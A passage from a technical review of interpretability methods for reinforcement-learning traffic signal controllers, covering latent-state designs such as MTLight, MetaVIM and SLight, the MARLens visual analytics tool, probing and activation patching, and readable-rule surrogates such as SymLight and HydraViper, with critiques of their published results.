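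## What the trained networks represent internally: MARLens and latent-state controllers

Unlike the planner of Nguyen and colleagues, most learned controllers don't produce a readable forecast. Any information they have learned about upcoming traffic or how the next signal behaves is encoded in the network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Some researchers have tried to make networks encode this information, while others have tried to extract it from networks after ordinary training.

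The word "latent" has two meanings in this work. A latent factor is a condition that affects how a decision turns out but that no input reports directly, such as the demand pattern, the vehicles about to arrive or a neighbour's policy. A latent state is a vector, a list of numbers, that the network computes from its inputs before choosing an action. The two need not correspond, so an auditor would like to know whether a given vector tracks a given condition and whether the choice of phase depends on that vector.

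### How a hidden condition gets into the numbers

Suppose six vehicles are waiting at a red light on the eastbound road. They may have arrived two at a time over the last three ten-second steps, or all six may have arrived in the first step and none since. A network that receives only the current count must treat the two cases alike, although more vehicles are probably on the way in the first case.

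A recurrent network also carries numbers forward from step to step. For example, one number might start at zero and, at each step, become the average of its old value and the new arrivals. Arrivals of 2, 2 and 2 would take it to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, while arrivals of 6, 0 and 0 would take it to 3, 1.5 and then 0.75. Its final value distinguishes the two cases because it tracks a latent factor, the recent arrival rate.

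Training can produce such a rule without anyone writing it. It adjusts the weights to raise the reward or reduce a prediction error, so if a running estimate of arrivals helps, the weights drift towards producing one. The network can learn about a neighbour's policy in the same way, since a signal that holds its green longer sends longer platoons. But the reward is a noisy guide to the quality of any one estimate, because queues depend on much else. MTLight and MetaVIM therefore also train their networks to make predictions.

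### MTLight: four predictions on the side

MTLight is a DQN with a second network attached. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MTLIGHT*, give the DQN the usual local inputs, the vehicle count in each incoming lane and the current phase. The second network receives these too, along with recent histories of four traffic statistics drawn from the wider road network: incoming vehicles, average travel time, queue length and vehicles present. It passes them through a recurrent layer and learns to predict four things:

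- the mean and variance of the arrival rate since the run began;
- the mean and variance of travel time among vehicles that have finished their trips;
- the average number of queued vehicles at the next step;
- the number of vehicles now in the road network.

The simulator supplies the true values, so the network can learn from its errors. The layers common to all four predictions produce a task-shared latent state, and four separate branches, one per prediction, produce a task-specific one. (Zhu and colleagues also call these the "apparent" and "mental" states, but swap the names partway through.) The policy then chooses its phase from the local observation *o* and both vectors, and training maximises

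J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(t+1) ], with actions drawn from π(a | o, o_shared, o_specific),

where the reward *r* is the negative of the queues on the incoming lanes. The predictions and the policy train at the same time.

To find out which parts matter, the researchers trained reduced versions and ran them on four cities' road networks, each with recorded traffic and with an artificial peak. The table gives the average travel time over the eight scenarios.

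| Version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| DQN with local inputs only | 1,325 |
| DQN with the four histories as extra inputs | 1,258 |
| DQN with the task-specific state | 1,007 |
| DQN with the task-shared state | 872 |
| MTLight, with both | 748 |

Extra data alone cut travel time by 5 per cent, while the two latent states together cut it by 44 per cent. This suggests that how the controller processes the data matters more than the extra data itself. But the versions with latent states also had a recurrent layer and more weights than the version with only extra data. A fairer comparison would keep the whole second network, drop only the prediction tasks, and train it on the reward alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the predictions and how much from the memory.

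The starting point, a plain DQN, was also weak. It did worse than max-pressure, a formula that needs no training, which averaged 994 seconds over the same eight scenarios (the published table misprints this as 1,388). In Shenzhen with recorded traffic, max-pressure beat even the full MTLight, 389 seconds to 403.

Zhu and colleagues call the resulting strategy interpretable because MTLight gave left-turn phases 15.3 per cent of the time in Hangzhou, where 14 per cent of vehicles turn left. This describes the controller's behaviour, which an outsider could measure by timing the signals. A fixed-time plan with the same shares would match the traffic just as well.

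### MetaVIM: each junction as its own task

The same group had earlier built a controller with a latent state of only five numbers. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Variationally Intrinsic Motivated Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Traffic Signal Control*, treat each junction as a separate but related task. All junctions share one policy, which uses the five numbers, called *m*, to identify the kind of junction it is running. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a program trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

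At each step an encoder, again a recurrent network, reads the junction's own past observations, actions and rewards. It outputs five means and five standard deviations, and the controller draws *m* from the corresponding normal distributions. The policy, a network with two layers of 32 units, then uses the current observation and *m* to choose a phase.

The encoder learns through four decoders, which exist only during training. Two of them use *m* to predict the next reward and the next observation from what the junction itself saw and did. The other two make the same predictions with a neighbour's action as an additional input. Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

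E[ Σ_t ( log p(r) + log p′(r) + log p(o) + log p′(o) ) ] − KL( q(m | history) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The four logarithms are higher when the decoders gave high probability to the reward *r* and observation *o* that followed, with *p*′ marking the decoders that know the neighbour's action. The last term is a penalty on information. It is zero when the encoder outputs the same standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for every junction, and it grows as the output departs from that. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of about 0.82. Moving a number away from its default is worthwhile only if the predictions improve by more than the penalty. For example, it is worth encoding whether a junction's east–west road is always busy or quiet, because the two kinds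 of junction produce different sequences of queues and distinguishing them improves the predictions.

The decoders also help set the policy's reward, which is the usual reward for short queues plus α times an intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward is the negative of the gap between the predictions made with and without each neighbour's action. For example, if the decoder without the neighbour's action predicts a reward of −12, the decoder with it predicts −15, and their predicted observations differ by 2, the intrinsic reward is −(3 + 2) = −5. This favours actions whose outcomes depend little on what the neighbour does, which is a way to reduce interference without messages between junctions. Only the encoder and the policy run at the junction.

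Zhu and colleagues trained five versions on the road networks of Hangzhou, Jinan, New York and Shenzhen. They reported travel times in seconds under recorded demand, a light artificial peak and a heavy one, which are averaged here over the four cities.

| Version | Recorded | Light peak | Heavy peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 553 | 961 | 1,777 |
| With *m* | 369 | 684 | 1,660 |
| With *m* and the observation half of the intrinsic reward | 426 | 765 | 1,474 |
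| With *m* and the reward half | 412 | 728 | 1,441 |
| Full MetaVIM | 333 | 625 | 1,209 |

The latent variable shortened trips by about a third in recorded traffic but by only 7 per cent in the heavy peak, and in New York's heavy peak it made them slightly longer (1,835 seconds against 1,794). Most of the gain in heavy traffic came from the intrinsic reward. In lighter traffic, each half of the intrinsic reward made results worse by itself, and only the two together helped. Zhu and colleagues say that each half stabilises learning, which does not explain why either would do harm alone. Trips in the heavy peak averaged around half an hour in a one-hour simulation, which suggests that some versions faced more traffic than they could serve, so the Bristol objection to comparing travel times applies.

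The researchers then moved the controller trained in Hangzhou to the other three cities without retraining. Its travel times were on average 9 per cent longer than those of a version trained locally, compared with 38 per cent for independent DQN learners and 41 per cent for PressLight. The researchers credit the latent variable, which is plausible, but they did not test this by transferring the version without *m*.

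Zhu and colleagues also interpret σ as a measure of how familiar the controller is with its junction. If they are right, an operator could log five numbers per step and be alerted when the controller met traffic unlike its training. Their published tests measure travel time and do not show whether σ increases in unfamiliar conditions.

### Letting behaviour decide who shares a policy

MetaVIM adjusts a single policy with five numbers. Another way to address the trouble with parameter sharing is to keep several policies and use a latent state to choose among them. An earlier method, *GPLight* (2023), grouped junctions by their traffic features and gave each group its own policy. In *SLight* (ICML 2026), Ma, Zhu and colleagues object that traffic that looks similar can call for different decisions, depending on what the signal has just done and how that worked out.

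SLight therefore feeds each junction's recent observations, actions and rewards into a recurrent network, which turns them into a vector. Another network learns a handful of prototypes from recorded pairs of situations and actions, each prototype representing a typical way of responding to traffic. At every decision, the controller compares the junction's vector with the prototypes and runs the policy network for the closest one, so a junction can change groups from one decision to the next. SLight had the shortest average travel time on five of six datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, by 2 to 6 per cent, and was 0.9 per cent slower than the best rival on the sixth. On a larger New York road network, its average travel time was 857 seconds, against 1,054 for the next best method.

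In the smaller New York network, the four prototypes handled 27, 23, 25 and 25 per cent of decisions. Ma and colleagues describe them as heavy north–south traffic, light north–south traffic, mixed load and balanced. Chen and colleagues' system, CROSS, works similarly. It combines the traffic state, current phase and junction layout into one vector, assigns that vector to clusters, and uses the clusters to select which of several expert networks act.

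Such designs let an auditor log which policy was in charge when a side street waited too long. The labels are less reliable than the log, because researchers assigned them after looking at the traffic in which each prototype came up. An even split of decisions does not show that the four networks differ, since two of them might have learned nearly the same policy. Running all four on the same queues and comparing the phases they choose would show whether they do.

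Some methods use a latent state only during training. *MacLight* (Lee, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the condition of the whole road network into a vector, but only PPO's critic receives it. The policy works from local observations, so studying the vector would teach an auditor about training but nothing directly about why the policy chose a particular green light.

### A map of sixteen agents

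Few builders design controllers with a readable latent state, so researchers have also looked for structure in networks that were not designed to be readable. Guo (2019), in a master's thesis at the University of California, Davis, trained sixteen DQN agents on a simulated four-by-four grid of junctions. Each agent received its neighbours' observations as well as its own, and its reward covered both. In tests the average delay was 35 per cent lower than under max-pressure.

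Guo then drew a map for each agent with t-SNE, which plots long vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. Each dot was one situation, coloured by the phase the network chose. At the four corner junctions, the dots split into two clear groups. The maps of the four inner junctions had larger main clusters than those of the junctions along the edges, and looked like rotated copies of each other. Guo infers that traffic at the inner junctions is more complicated, and adds that the similarity among them needs further experiments.

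The maps support less than that. t-SNE adjusts its scale around every point so that each has roughly the same effective number of close neighbours. This stretches dense groups and squeezes sparse ones, so the size of a cluster is a poor guide to how varied its situations are. Each agent also receives eleven numbers for itself and eleven for each neighbour, which makes 33 at a corner, 44 at an edge and 55 inside the grid, so the maps would differ somewhat even without any learning. It is also unclear what the dots represent. They are the network's first layer according to the caption, but the agents' local states according to the text. If the text is right, the maps show the traffic and not how the network represents it.

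Guo describes the corner agents as making clear, deterministic decisions, but such decisions did not guarantee good control. Compared with max-pressure, delay fell by 49 per cent at one corner but by only 2 per cent at another.

### MARLens: charts for four controllers

*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a set of linked charts for examining signal controllers that train together. The study uses a two-by-two grid of junctions where vehicles only drive straight and each signal has two phases, north–south and west–east. Every ten seconds a junction keeps its phase or switches, and a switch begins with three seconds of red in all directions. The reward is −(queue + 2 × switch), so a switch lowers it as much as two waiting vehicles. Each 1,600-second run has four equal stages of demand. In the first, 1,800 vehicles an hour travel west–east only, and in the second the same number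 travel north–south only. In the last two, both roads are in use, with 1,800 vehicles an hour on one and 600 on the other.

The training method, MADDPG, gives each junction its own actor and critic. The actor receives only local observations, while the critic also receives the observations and actions of the other three junctions.

MARLens users begin with a chart that ranks training runs by reward, queue length, travel time and loss of speed. A second view maps the traffic conditions of one run with t-SNE and shows how likely the agent at each junction is to give green in each direction. A third shows the agents' states, rewards and phases over time, and which inputs mattered most. A fourth imitates the actor and the critic with decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. The last view replays the simulation and shows the vehicles.

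MARLens measures the importance of inputs with SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among them. Suppose a network gives west–east green a probability of 0.5 on average, 0.7 if only the west–east queue is known, 0.6 if only the north–south queue is known, and 0.9 if both are. The west–east queue raises the probability by 0.2 when it is added first and by 0.3 when it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The north–south queue's share is 0.15, and the two add up to the total change of 0.4. SHAP and the decision trees need only inputs and outputs, and the t-SNE maps plot traffic, actions and rewards. MARLens does not display the hidden layers, so it shows how the controllers respond but not what they represent internally.

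#### What the experts found

Three of the six experts who advised on the project carried out case studies. In the first, a specialist compared the first training run with the last. At the start, every junction gave both directions about the same chance of a green. By the end, the junctions followed the main flow, and junction A1 held its north–south green until a queue had built up on the west–east road. The map of A1's states in the last stage showed two clusters, a small one with west–east green and a large one with north–south green. But the chosen action was one of the map's inputs, so the states could be expected to separate by action.

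In the second case study, an expert examined the junction A0 at four moments. When one road was much busier, the actor's tree showed A0 serving that road. At the third moment the two roads had similar numbers of vehicles, so the expert turned to the critic's tree, which depended mainly on conditions at the neighbouring junction A1. She concluded that A0 gave green to west–east traffic to avoid interrupting A1, and interpreted this as cooperation. That conclusion does not follow, because the critic plays no part in choosing phases after training and so can't have directly affected the decision. The critic may have shaped A0's weights during training, and A0 may have learned to fit in with A1. But demand at that moment was three times as heavy west–east as north–south, and some sign of this in A0's own lanes could have produced the same choice.

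The third case study was the most useful for an audit. An expert noticed a training run with the lowest speed loss of all but a poor reward. Two junctions had kept the west–east green on for the entire run. Vehicles on that road rarely slowed, which kept the average speed loss low, while the north–south road jammed until vehicles blocked the junctions. In the final test run, he found a few vehicles stranded on a west–east approach to junction B1 during the stage when all new traffic was north–south. B1's tree for the actor tested only the opposite approach, which was empty, and the critic rated the situation highly. He recommended adding waiting time to the reward or limiting the length of each phase, as conventional controllers have done for decades with a maximum green.

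The replay showed that the vehicles were stuck, but the explanation for why rests on the tree, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the trees agree with the networks they imitate. A simple test would have been to put ten vehicles on the neglected approach, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether B1 changed its phase. If it did, the network was responding to that road even though the tree ignored it.

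The experts said they could compare strategies across training runs more easily than with their usual tools, and one thought the trees could help set thresholds for a reward that changes with traffic. Ten traffic engineering students (twelve elsewhere in the article) then tried the system after a twenty-minute demonstration. They filled in a questionnaire on how helpful and clear they found MARLens, and their average score was above 5.7 on a seven-point scale for every question. The questionnaire did not check whether their explanations of the controllers were correct, and no second group attempted the tasks with another tool. The test traffic was also identical to the training traffic, so users could not learn how the controllers handle new traffic.

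*SPOTting the Future* (August 2026) raises another objection to SHAP. It describes a simulated signal where a human operator decides whether to follow the network's recommendation, and shows that explanations of a single time step can miss warning signs that looking several steps ahead would reveal.

### Present in the network, or used by it

A cluster on a map of the network's internal vectors shows that situations of one kind produce similar vectors. A probe gives more precise evidence. It is a simple model trained to predict a latent factor, such as the demand pattern, from the internal vector. If it predicts well, the vector contains information about that factor. Both kinds of evidence are correlational, and neither shows that the information affects the choice of phase.

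A hypothetical controller has an internal vector of two numbers, *u* for the recent arrival rate on the east–west road and *v* for the queue there. It gives that road green when 0.02*u* + *v* is more than 6. With *u* = 10 and *v* = 4, the sum is 4.2, so the light stays red. Doubling *u* raises the sum only to 4.4 and the light stays red, while doubling *v* raises it to 8.2 and turns the light green. A probe could read the arrival rate from this vector perfectly, even though the controller barely uses it. Correlations are especially easy to find in traffic, because queues, arrivals and time of day vary together. Even a network with random weights would produce different vectors for rush hour and midnight, since its inputs differ.

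Interventional evidence comes from changing the vector and observing how the controller's action changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the most common procedure, which is to run the network on one input, save some of its internal values, run it on another input with the saved values written in, and observe how the output changes. For a signal, the two runs should have the same current queues but different histories, one with heavy east–west arrivals and one with light. If writing the vector from the heavy run into the light run makes the controller extend its east–west green, the controller uses what the vector carries about past traffic. If the current queues also differed, a change of phase might reflect only the queues.

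Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the choice of metric also matters. If an experimenter counts only phase changes, a patch that raises the probability of east–west green from 0.49 to 0.51 is recorded as a success, while one that raises it from 0.51 to 0.95 is recorded as having no effect.

Researchers have done such experiments on other networks. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied navigation networks. Starting one from a saved internal state cut its typical convergence time from about 250 steps to 50. Randomising all but a few dimensions of that state preserved the gain, while randomising those few eliminated it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), the networks' internal states formed clusters. Suppressing a particular set of neurons stopped the networks from moving between clusters, but suppressing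 control neurons did not. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), adding one vector to the internal values of a policy trained by reinforcement learning often made it go to the top-right corner of the maze.

In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues built multi-agent policies that must pass their information through a set of concepts people can understand. By altering these concepts, they could detect whether the agents had learned to coordinate, even when the task did not require it. This method depends on the network being designed for it, and a city that buys a finished controller cannot count on that.

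In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) review methods for interpreting networks after training. Besides probes and patching, they list steering, which adds a vector to push behaviour in a chosen direction, as in the maze; sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into many separate features in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning; and circuit analysis, which traces the path from input to output through the network's components. They suggest using these methods to find agents with similar roles, decode learned messages and detect biases. They also warn that the resulting explanations can be illusory and often predict little, and that nobody has a true explanation to compare them with.

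Literature searches in early December 2026 found no study that changes the internal vector of a trained traffic-signal network and records the effect on its choice of phase. In the MTLight and MetaVIM experiments, each reduced version was a new network trained from the start without the missing part. The results show that training with a latent state gives better controllers. They do not show what the finished policy does with the state at a given moment, or that the state tracks the condition its builders had in mind.

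MetaVIM would be an easy place to start, because its policy receives the latent variable as five separate numbers. An experimenter could pair the observation from a balanced junction with the five numbers from a junction with heavy east–west traffic, and compare the probabilities of the four phases before and after the swap. Repeating this for thousands of recorded situations would show how often the latent variable decides the phase, and in which traffic conditions. SLight's code is public, so anyone with a simulator could try the equivalent on SLight by forcing a junction to use a different prototype.

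## Replacing the neural network with readable rules: regulatable functions, SymLight and HydraViper

If a controller's decisions came from a formula short enough to print, people could read the formula instead of swapping numbers inside the controller. Researchers have tried to build such controllers in two ways. Some give the controller a readable form before training and let training fill in the details. Others train a neural network as usual and then fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its decisions. MARLens produces its decision trees this way.

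A surrogate can replace the network at a junction or only help to explain it. Differences between the two hardly matter to an auditor when the surrogate controls the lights, because the auditor is then reading the controller itself. But if the network still controls the lights, the surrogate gives a wrong explanation for every decision on which the two differ.

### A formula that each input pushes one way

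Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, fixed the shape of the formula in advance. Each permitted pair of phases gets a score, and the pair with the highest score gets the green light. They call the formula regulatable if each input always pushes the score in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. An ordinary neural network doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a longer queue raises a score in light traffic, a regulatable formula cannot let it lower that score in heavy traffic.

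Their formula for one pair of phases is

score = [ Σ_φ Σ_i (w_i · s_i)^(p_i) ] × [ Σ_j (w′_j · f_j)^(p′_j) ]

where φ runs over the two phases in the pair and *s* stands for six measurements of each phase: stopped vehicles, approaching vehicles, total time stopped, average time stopped, stopped vehicles per lane, and the average speed of approaching vehicles. The bracket on the right adjusts the score for the cost of switching. One of its four flags *f* is 1 and the others are 0, depending on how much clearance time a change to this pair would need. Training sets the weights *w* and the exponents *p*. That makes 32 adjustable numbers per pair, or 352 at the junction in the experiment, which allows 11 pairs.

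If the weights are positive, an engineer can tell from the sign of each exponent whether its measurement raises or lowers the score. For example, if all the exponents on phase 2's queue are positive, a longer queue there raises the score of every pair that contains phase 2 and leaves all other scores unchanged, so it can never take the green away from phase 2. This follows from algebra and holds even for queues that never came up in simulation.

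Engineers can also adjust the formula. In an illustration where each direction's score is a weighted sum, westbound traffic keeps the green with 22.53 points against 19.31 for eastbound. Nearly half the westbound score, 11.04 points, comes from the speed of vehicles approaching in the left-turn lane. The queue in the eastbound left-turn lane contributes 5.32 points to the eastbound score. An engineer who knows that this lane is too short for its usual queue can raise the queue's weight, and an increase of a little over 60 per cent would give eastbound traffic the green.

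The guarantee covers individual measurements, but one car changes several of them at once. When a fourth vehicle joins three that have each waited 40 seconds, the number of stopped vehicles rises but the average time stopped falls to 30 seconds. If the average has a large weight, the new arrival could lower the score of its own phase. Ault and colleagues also assume that a regulatable formula is interpretable, and did not test whether engineers can make sense of 352 numbers.

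When the researchers put the formula in place of the network in ordinary Q-learning, it failed to reach a reasonable policy even in artificially light traffic, because it could not represent the long-run values that the method needs. They therefore trained a neural Q-network alongside it. The formula controlled the signals throughout, while the network learned from the results and the formula learned to imitate the network. Copying the network's Q-values worked badly. Copying only its top choice, with a target of 1 for that phase pair and 0 for the rest, worked best. So even this "directly trained" formula depended on a neural network during training.

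The test used a SUMO model of a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles on a typical day, with recorded traffic from three days in 2019. The formula that imitated the network's top choice had up to 19.4 per cent less delay than actuated control. The researchers also tuned the formula without a teacher, using an evolutionary search that tries many sets of parameters and keeps the better ones. The search needed about 4,600 simulated days to converge, too many to run on a real street, but it produced delays competitive with the network's. They estimate that the formula can reduce delay by at most 30 per cent. The plain Q-network still beat the formulas that learned by imitation.

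The actuated signal in this test had a maximum green of 300 seconds, compared with a typical 70 for a fast main road, so a better-tuned signal might have wasted less time. The formula also received speeds and waiting times that ordinary loop detectors don't supply.

### Searching for a formula

*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) searches for a formula that gives a priority to a single traffic movement, such as northbound straight ahead, without fixing the formula's shape in advance. The formula can use four measurements of the lane that vehicles leave and the same four for the lane they enter: the number of waiting vehicles, the number of all vehicles, the number close enough to the next stop line to cross it in one green, and how full the lane is. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements in each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total. Every junction uses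 the same formula.

The search program writes a formula as a list of symbols, with at most six operations chosen from addition, negation, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. For example, the list +, −, ×, WO, WI, WI stands for WI × WI − WO, where WI and WO count waiting vehicles on the incoming and outgoing lanes. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which picks a promising unfinished list, adds a symbol, fills in the rest partly at random and tests the finished formula in the simulator. For each unfinished list along the way, the program records the best result that any of its completions has achieved.

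The random part favours combinations found in the ten best formulas so far. Suppose multiplication is applied to 20 symbols in those formulas, and 12 of them are DI, the count of nearby vehicles on the incoming lane. The program chooses DI as the next symbol to multiply with probability (12 + 1)/(20 + 14), or 38 per cent, instead of 1 in 14. A formula's score is the reciprocal of the average travel time over the whole road network, so no junction has a local reward that conflicts with shortening trips.

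At one Hangzhou junction the search found

priority = LI × DI²

LI is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. DI is the number of vehicles near the stop line divided by all vehicles at the junction. If the junction has 40 vehicles, the combined capacity is 60, and one lane holds 12 vehicles, all near the stop line, that lane's priority is LI × DI² = 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. If the same 12 vehicles were split evenly between two lanes, the total would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0045, a quarter as much, so the formula strongly favours long queues in single lanes.

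Reading the formula also reveals a fault that a log of ordinary traffic might not show. A lone car in a side street has a priority of about 0.00001 and loses to any phase with two cars in one lane. Its priority does not grow with waiting time, so it could wait for as long as other lanes kept refilling, unless the cabinet equipment enforces a maximum green. The formula leaves out the number of vehicles on the exit road too. This omission is harmless at a single simulated junction, but it could cause spillback on a short road between two junctions.

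Liao and colleagues tested SymLight on six road networks. It had the shortest average travel time on all of them, although on some its lead over other readable methods could have been due to chance. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three of the networks. FRAP, MPLight and TinyLight are neural controllers, and π-Light is an earlier method that searches for short programs.

| Controller | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 | Los Angeles |
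|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 121 | 139 | 588 |
| FRAP | 130 | 137 | 720 |
| MPLight | 120 | 123 | 578 |
| TinyLight | 103 | 121 | 490 |
| π-Light | 92 | 119 | 446 |
| SymLight | 90 | 119 | 410 |

The Los Angeles figures come from half-hour simulations in which 13 to 38 vehicles a minute finished their trips, depending on the controller. Under the weaker controllers, many vehicles must still have been on the road at the end, so the Bristol objection to comparing travel times applies.

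The best formulas used different inputs on different road networks, but measurements of the incoming lane generally appeared more often than measurements of the exit. Two of the six networks are single junctions, where no downstream signal can back traffic up, so this pattern may not hold in congested districts.

### Whether a short formula costs performance

A neural network with the same inputs could reproduce LI × DI² closely, so when a network does worse than the formula, the cause is its training rather than a limit on what it can represent. Training results vary widely. MPLight averaged 120 seconds at the first Hangzhou junction, with a spread of 43 seconds either way. It averaged 101 seconds at what appears to be the same junction in a later comparison, *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),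 so part of SymLight's lead there may be due to poor training of the controllers it was compared with.

Formulas held up better than neural networks when moved to another city. Liao and colleagues ran controllers trained at the second Hangzhou junction unchanged in Los Angeles. SymLight's travel time was 462 seconds, compared with 410 for a formula found there, while MPLight's rose from 578 to 865, far worse than max-pressure. A formula with six operations can fit few of the peculiarities of its training traffic.

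*EvoSignal* (2026) compares its control programs with a stronger set of controllers. A large language model rewrote the programs over 200 rounds, and a simulator scored them. The finished programs run without the language model. On the Jinan traffic used for the search, one program had an average travel time of 271.9 seconds, against 274.0 for the best of 12 other controllers, six of them neural, and 281.6 for max-pressure. It also ranked first or second on travel time, queue length and waiting time when moved unchanged to four other sets of traffic. A program that gave more weight to waiting time had a waiting time of 34.3 seconds, against 43.2 for the best of the 12, but four of the 12 had shorter travel times.

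Readable programs can thus match good neural controllers on standard tests, but their advantage in travel time was only about 1 per cent and did not hold uniformly in heavier traffic. They were also much longer than LI × DI². The better program for travel time combines pressure, waiting and approaching vehicles, congestion on the exits, and the time since each phase was last green, with weights that change as the junction fills up. An auditor can inspect every line but can't quickly understand the whole program.

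Neural controllers should have their clearest advantage where the best choice depends on later events. *SignalClaw* (2026), another method for evolving readable rules, acknowledges a gap here and proposes rules that would account for future conditions, such as whether clearing a queue now would prevent spillback 30 seconds later. Tests on ordinary recorded traffic may include few such situations, so they may understate the performance lost by using a short formula.

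### Extracting decision trees for several junctions

The alternative is to keep the neural network as a teacher and copy it. An earlier method, VIPER, turns a network into a decision tree over repeated rounds. In each round, the tree runs the simulated signal, the network labels each situation with the phase it would have chosen, and the program trains a new tree on all the labelled data so far. It matters that the tree runs the signal, because its small mistakes soon create queues that the network would never have produced, and the next tree needs examples of how to handle them.

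VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice of phase matters more. The weight is the gap between the network's estimate for its preferred phase and its estimate for the worst. If the estimates for four phases run from −192 to −196, the weight is 4. If they run from −192 to −312, the weight is 120, and the situation appears thirty times as often in the training data.

If each junction's network is copied separately, each tree is trained as though its neighbours were good neural controllers. In use, its neighbours are other imperfect trees, so the platoons that reach it differ from those in its training. To account for this, HydraViper, presented in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), lets the trees run all the junctions together and computes one weight for the whole team from the average of the agents' estimates under the best and the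 worst combination of phases.

Suppose two junctions share a short road. A wrong green at either one alone lowers the team's average by 2, but wrong greens at both fill the road and lower the average by 60. A method that considers one junction at a time gives this situation a weight of 2, while HydraViper gives it 60. HydraViper then trains a separate tree for each junction on the jointly weighted data, which takes much less computation than building all the trees together.

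The traffic tests used two corridors from the RESCO benchmark, Cologne with three signals and Ingolstadt with seven, and limited trees to four levels. IVIPER copies each junction's controller separately, while MAVIPER builds the trees jointly. The table shows the total queue length and the hours needed for extraction.

| Controller | Cologne queue | Ingolstadt queue | Cologne hours | Ingolstadt hours |
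|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPLight, the neural teacher | 18.9 | 23.0 | – | – |
| IVIPER | 22.1 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| MAVIPER | 25.9 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| HydraViper | 16.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| HydraViper, a tenth of the simulation runs | 18.8 | 21.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

HydraViper did best on both corridors, which supports weighting the data by team. When Chen and colleagues removed that weighting, the trees got worse, though less clearly in Cologne, where results varied a lot between runs. But the trees for different junctions don't always have to be extracted together. In Ingolstadt, IVIPER's separately extracted trees did about as well as the teacher, and on both corridors they beat MAVIPER's jointly built ones.

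In Ingolstadt, the trees also beat their teacher, MPLight, by more than the margin of error. MPLight was a weak teacher, with far longer delays than independent learners on both corridors in the original RESCO tests. A tree that clearly beats its teacher makes different decisions, so it is a new controller and doesn't reliably show how the old one works.

Chen and colleagues print one of the Ingolstadt trees. Its top test is whether at least two vehicles are queuing to turn left from the westbound side street. If so, the tree mostly serves turning traffic from the side street. Otherwise, it mostly serves the main road. All its other tests also compare a queue with a threshold. An engineer can follow the tree in a minute and see that, like LI × DI², it doesn't use waiting time. Because the threshold is two, a single car waiting to turn left could be passed over repeatedly while the main road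 stays busy. The researchers ran no user study, so it is still unknown whether such trees help engineers understand the signals in practice.

Extraction gets harder as the number of junctions grows, because computing the team weight means searching every combination of phases. Seven junctions have 1,944 combinations. Dividing them into two teams cut this to at most 72 and reduced the running time by up to 47 per cent, with little effect on queues. The RESCO districts and the New York road network with 196 junctions would need many such teams, and a team weight does not cover effects between teams.

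### How closely a surrogate matches the network

Queue lengths measure how well a surrogate controls traffic, but using it to explain the neural network also requires knowing how often the two agree. Xie and colleagues measured this agreement for five neural methods on seven road networks, with five traffic patterns each. They used a language model to propose short scoring formulas and kept those that did best on a combination of agreement and travel time. They also fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for each phase at each junction.

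Average agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, depending on the neural method. The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because that controller only decides whether to keep the current phase or move to the next, so random choices would agree half the time. Travel times under those formulas were on average 18 per cent longer than under the network, because the effects of a few wrong switches accumulated. When the formulas for the same network could choose freely among all phases, agreement fell to 0.48, but travel times were 23 per cent shorter than the network's.

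They also compared different ways of selecting formulas, averaged over 175 tests:

| Formulas selected for | Agreement with the network | Travel time compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.68 | 14% longer |
| Both | 0.64 | 8% shorter |
| Travel time only | 0.55 | 13% shorter |

A formula can match two-thirds of a network's decisions and still choose much worse on the rest. At one Hangzhou junction, max-pressure matched the network's decisions 81 per cent of the time, but its average travel time was 104 seconds against the network's 86. The extracted formula matched 93 per cent and averaged 84 seconds. An agreement rate needs a baseline such as max-pressure's, because any sensible rule will match a decent controller on the easy decisions.

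Rare situations barely affect a surrogate's average agreement with the network. A controller that decides every 20 seconds makes 4,320 decisions a day. If a blocked lane disturbs 1 per cent of them, a surrogate could differ from the network on all 43 and still agree with it 99 per cent of the time. VIPER's weighting helps only if the network's estimates show that the situation is important, and those estimates are least reliable in situations that were rare in training. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may do badly in states that are rare in the recorded data.

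They check each formula before accepting it. For example, a program multiplies each measure of demand by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and confirms that more demand never lowers a phase's score. This test covers only the values the program tries, whereas the regulatable function of Ault and colleagues has the property by construction. The checks are also done before the fitted bonuses are added. At the Hangzhou junction the bonuses were 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34, so the last phase needs a lead of 0.76 in the formula's score to beat either of the first two. The controller therefore favours some phases even though the formula looks neutral between them. Anyone who reads the bonuses can see this and ask the operator for a reason.

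### Asking questions of a log

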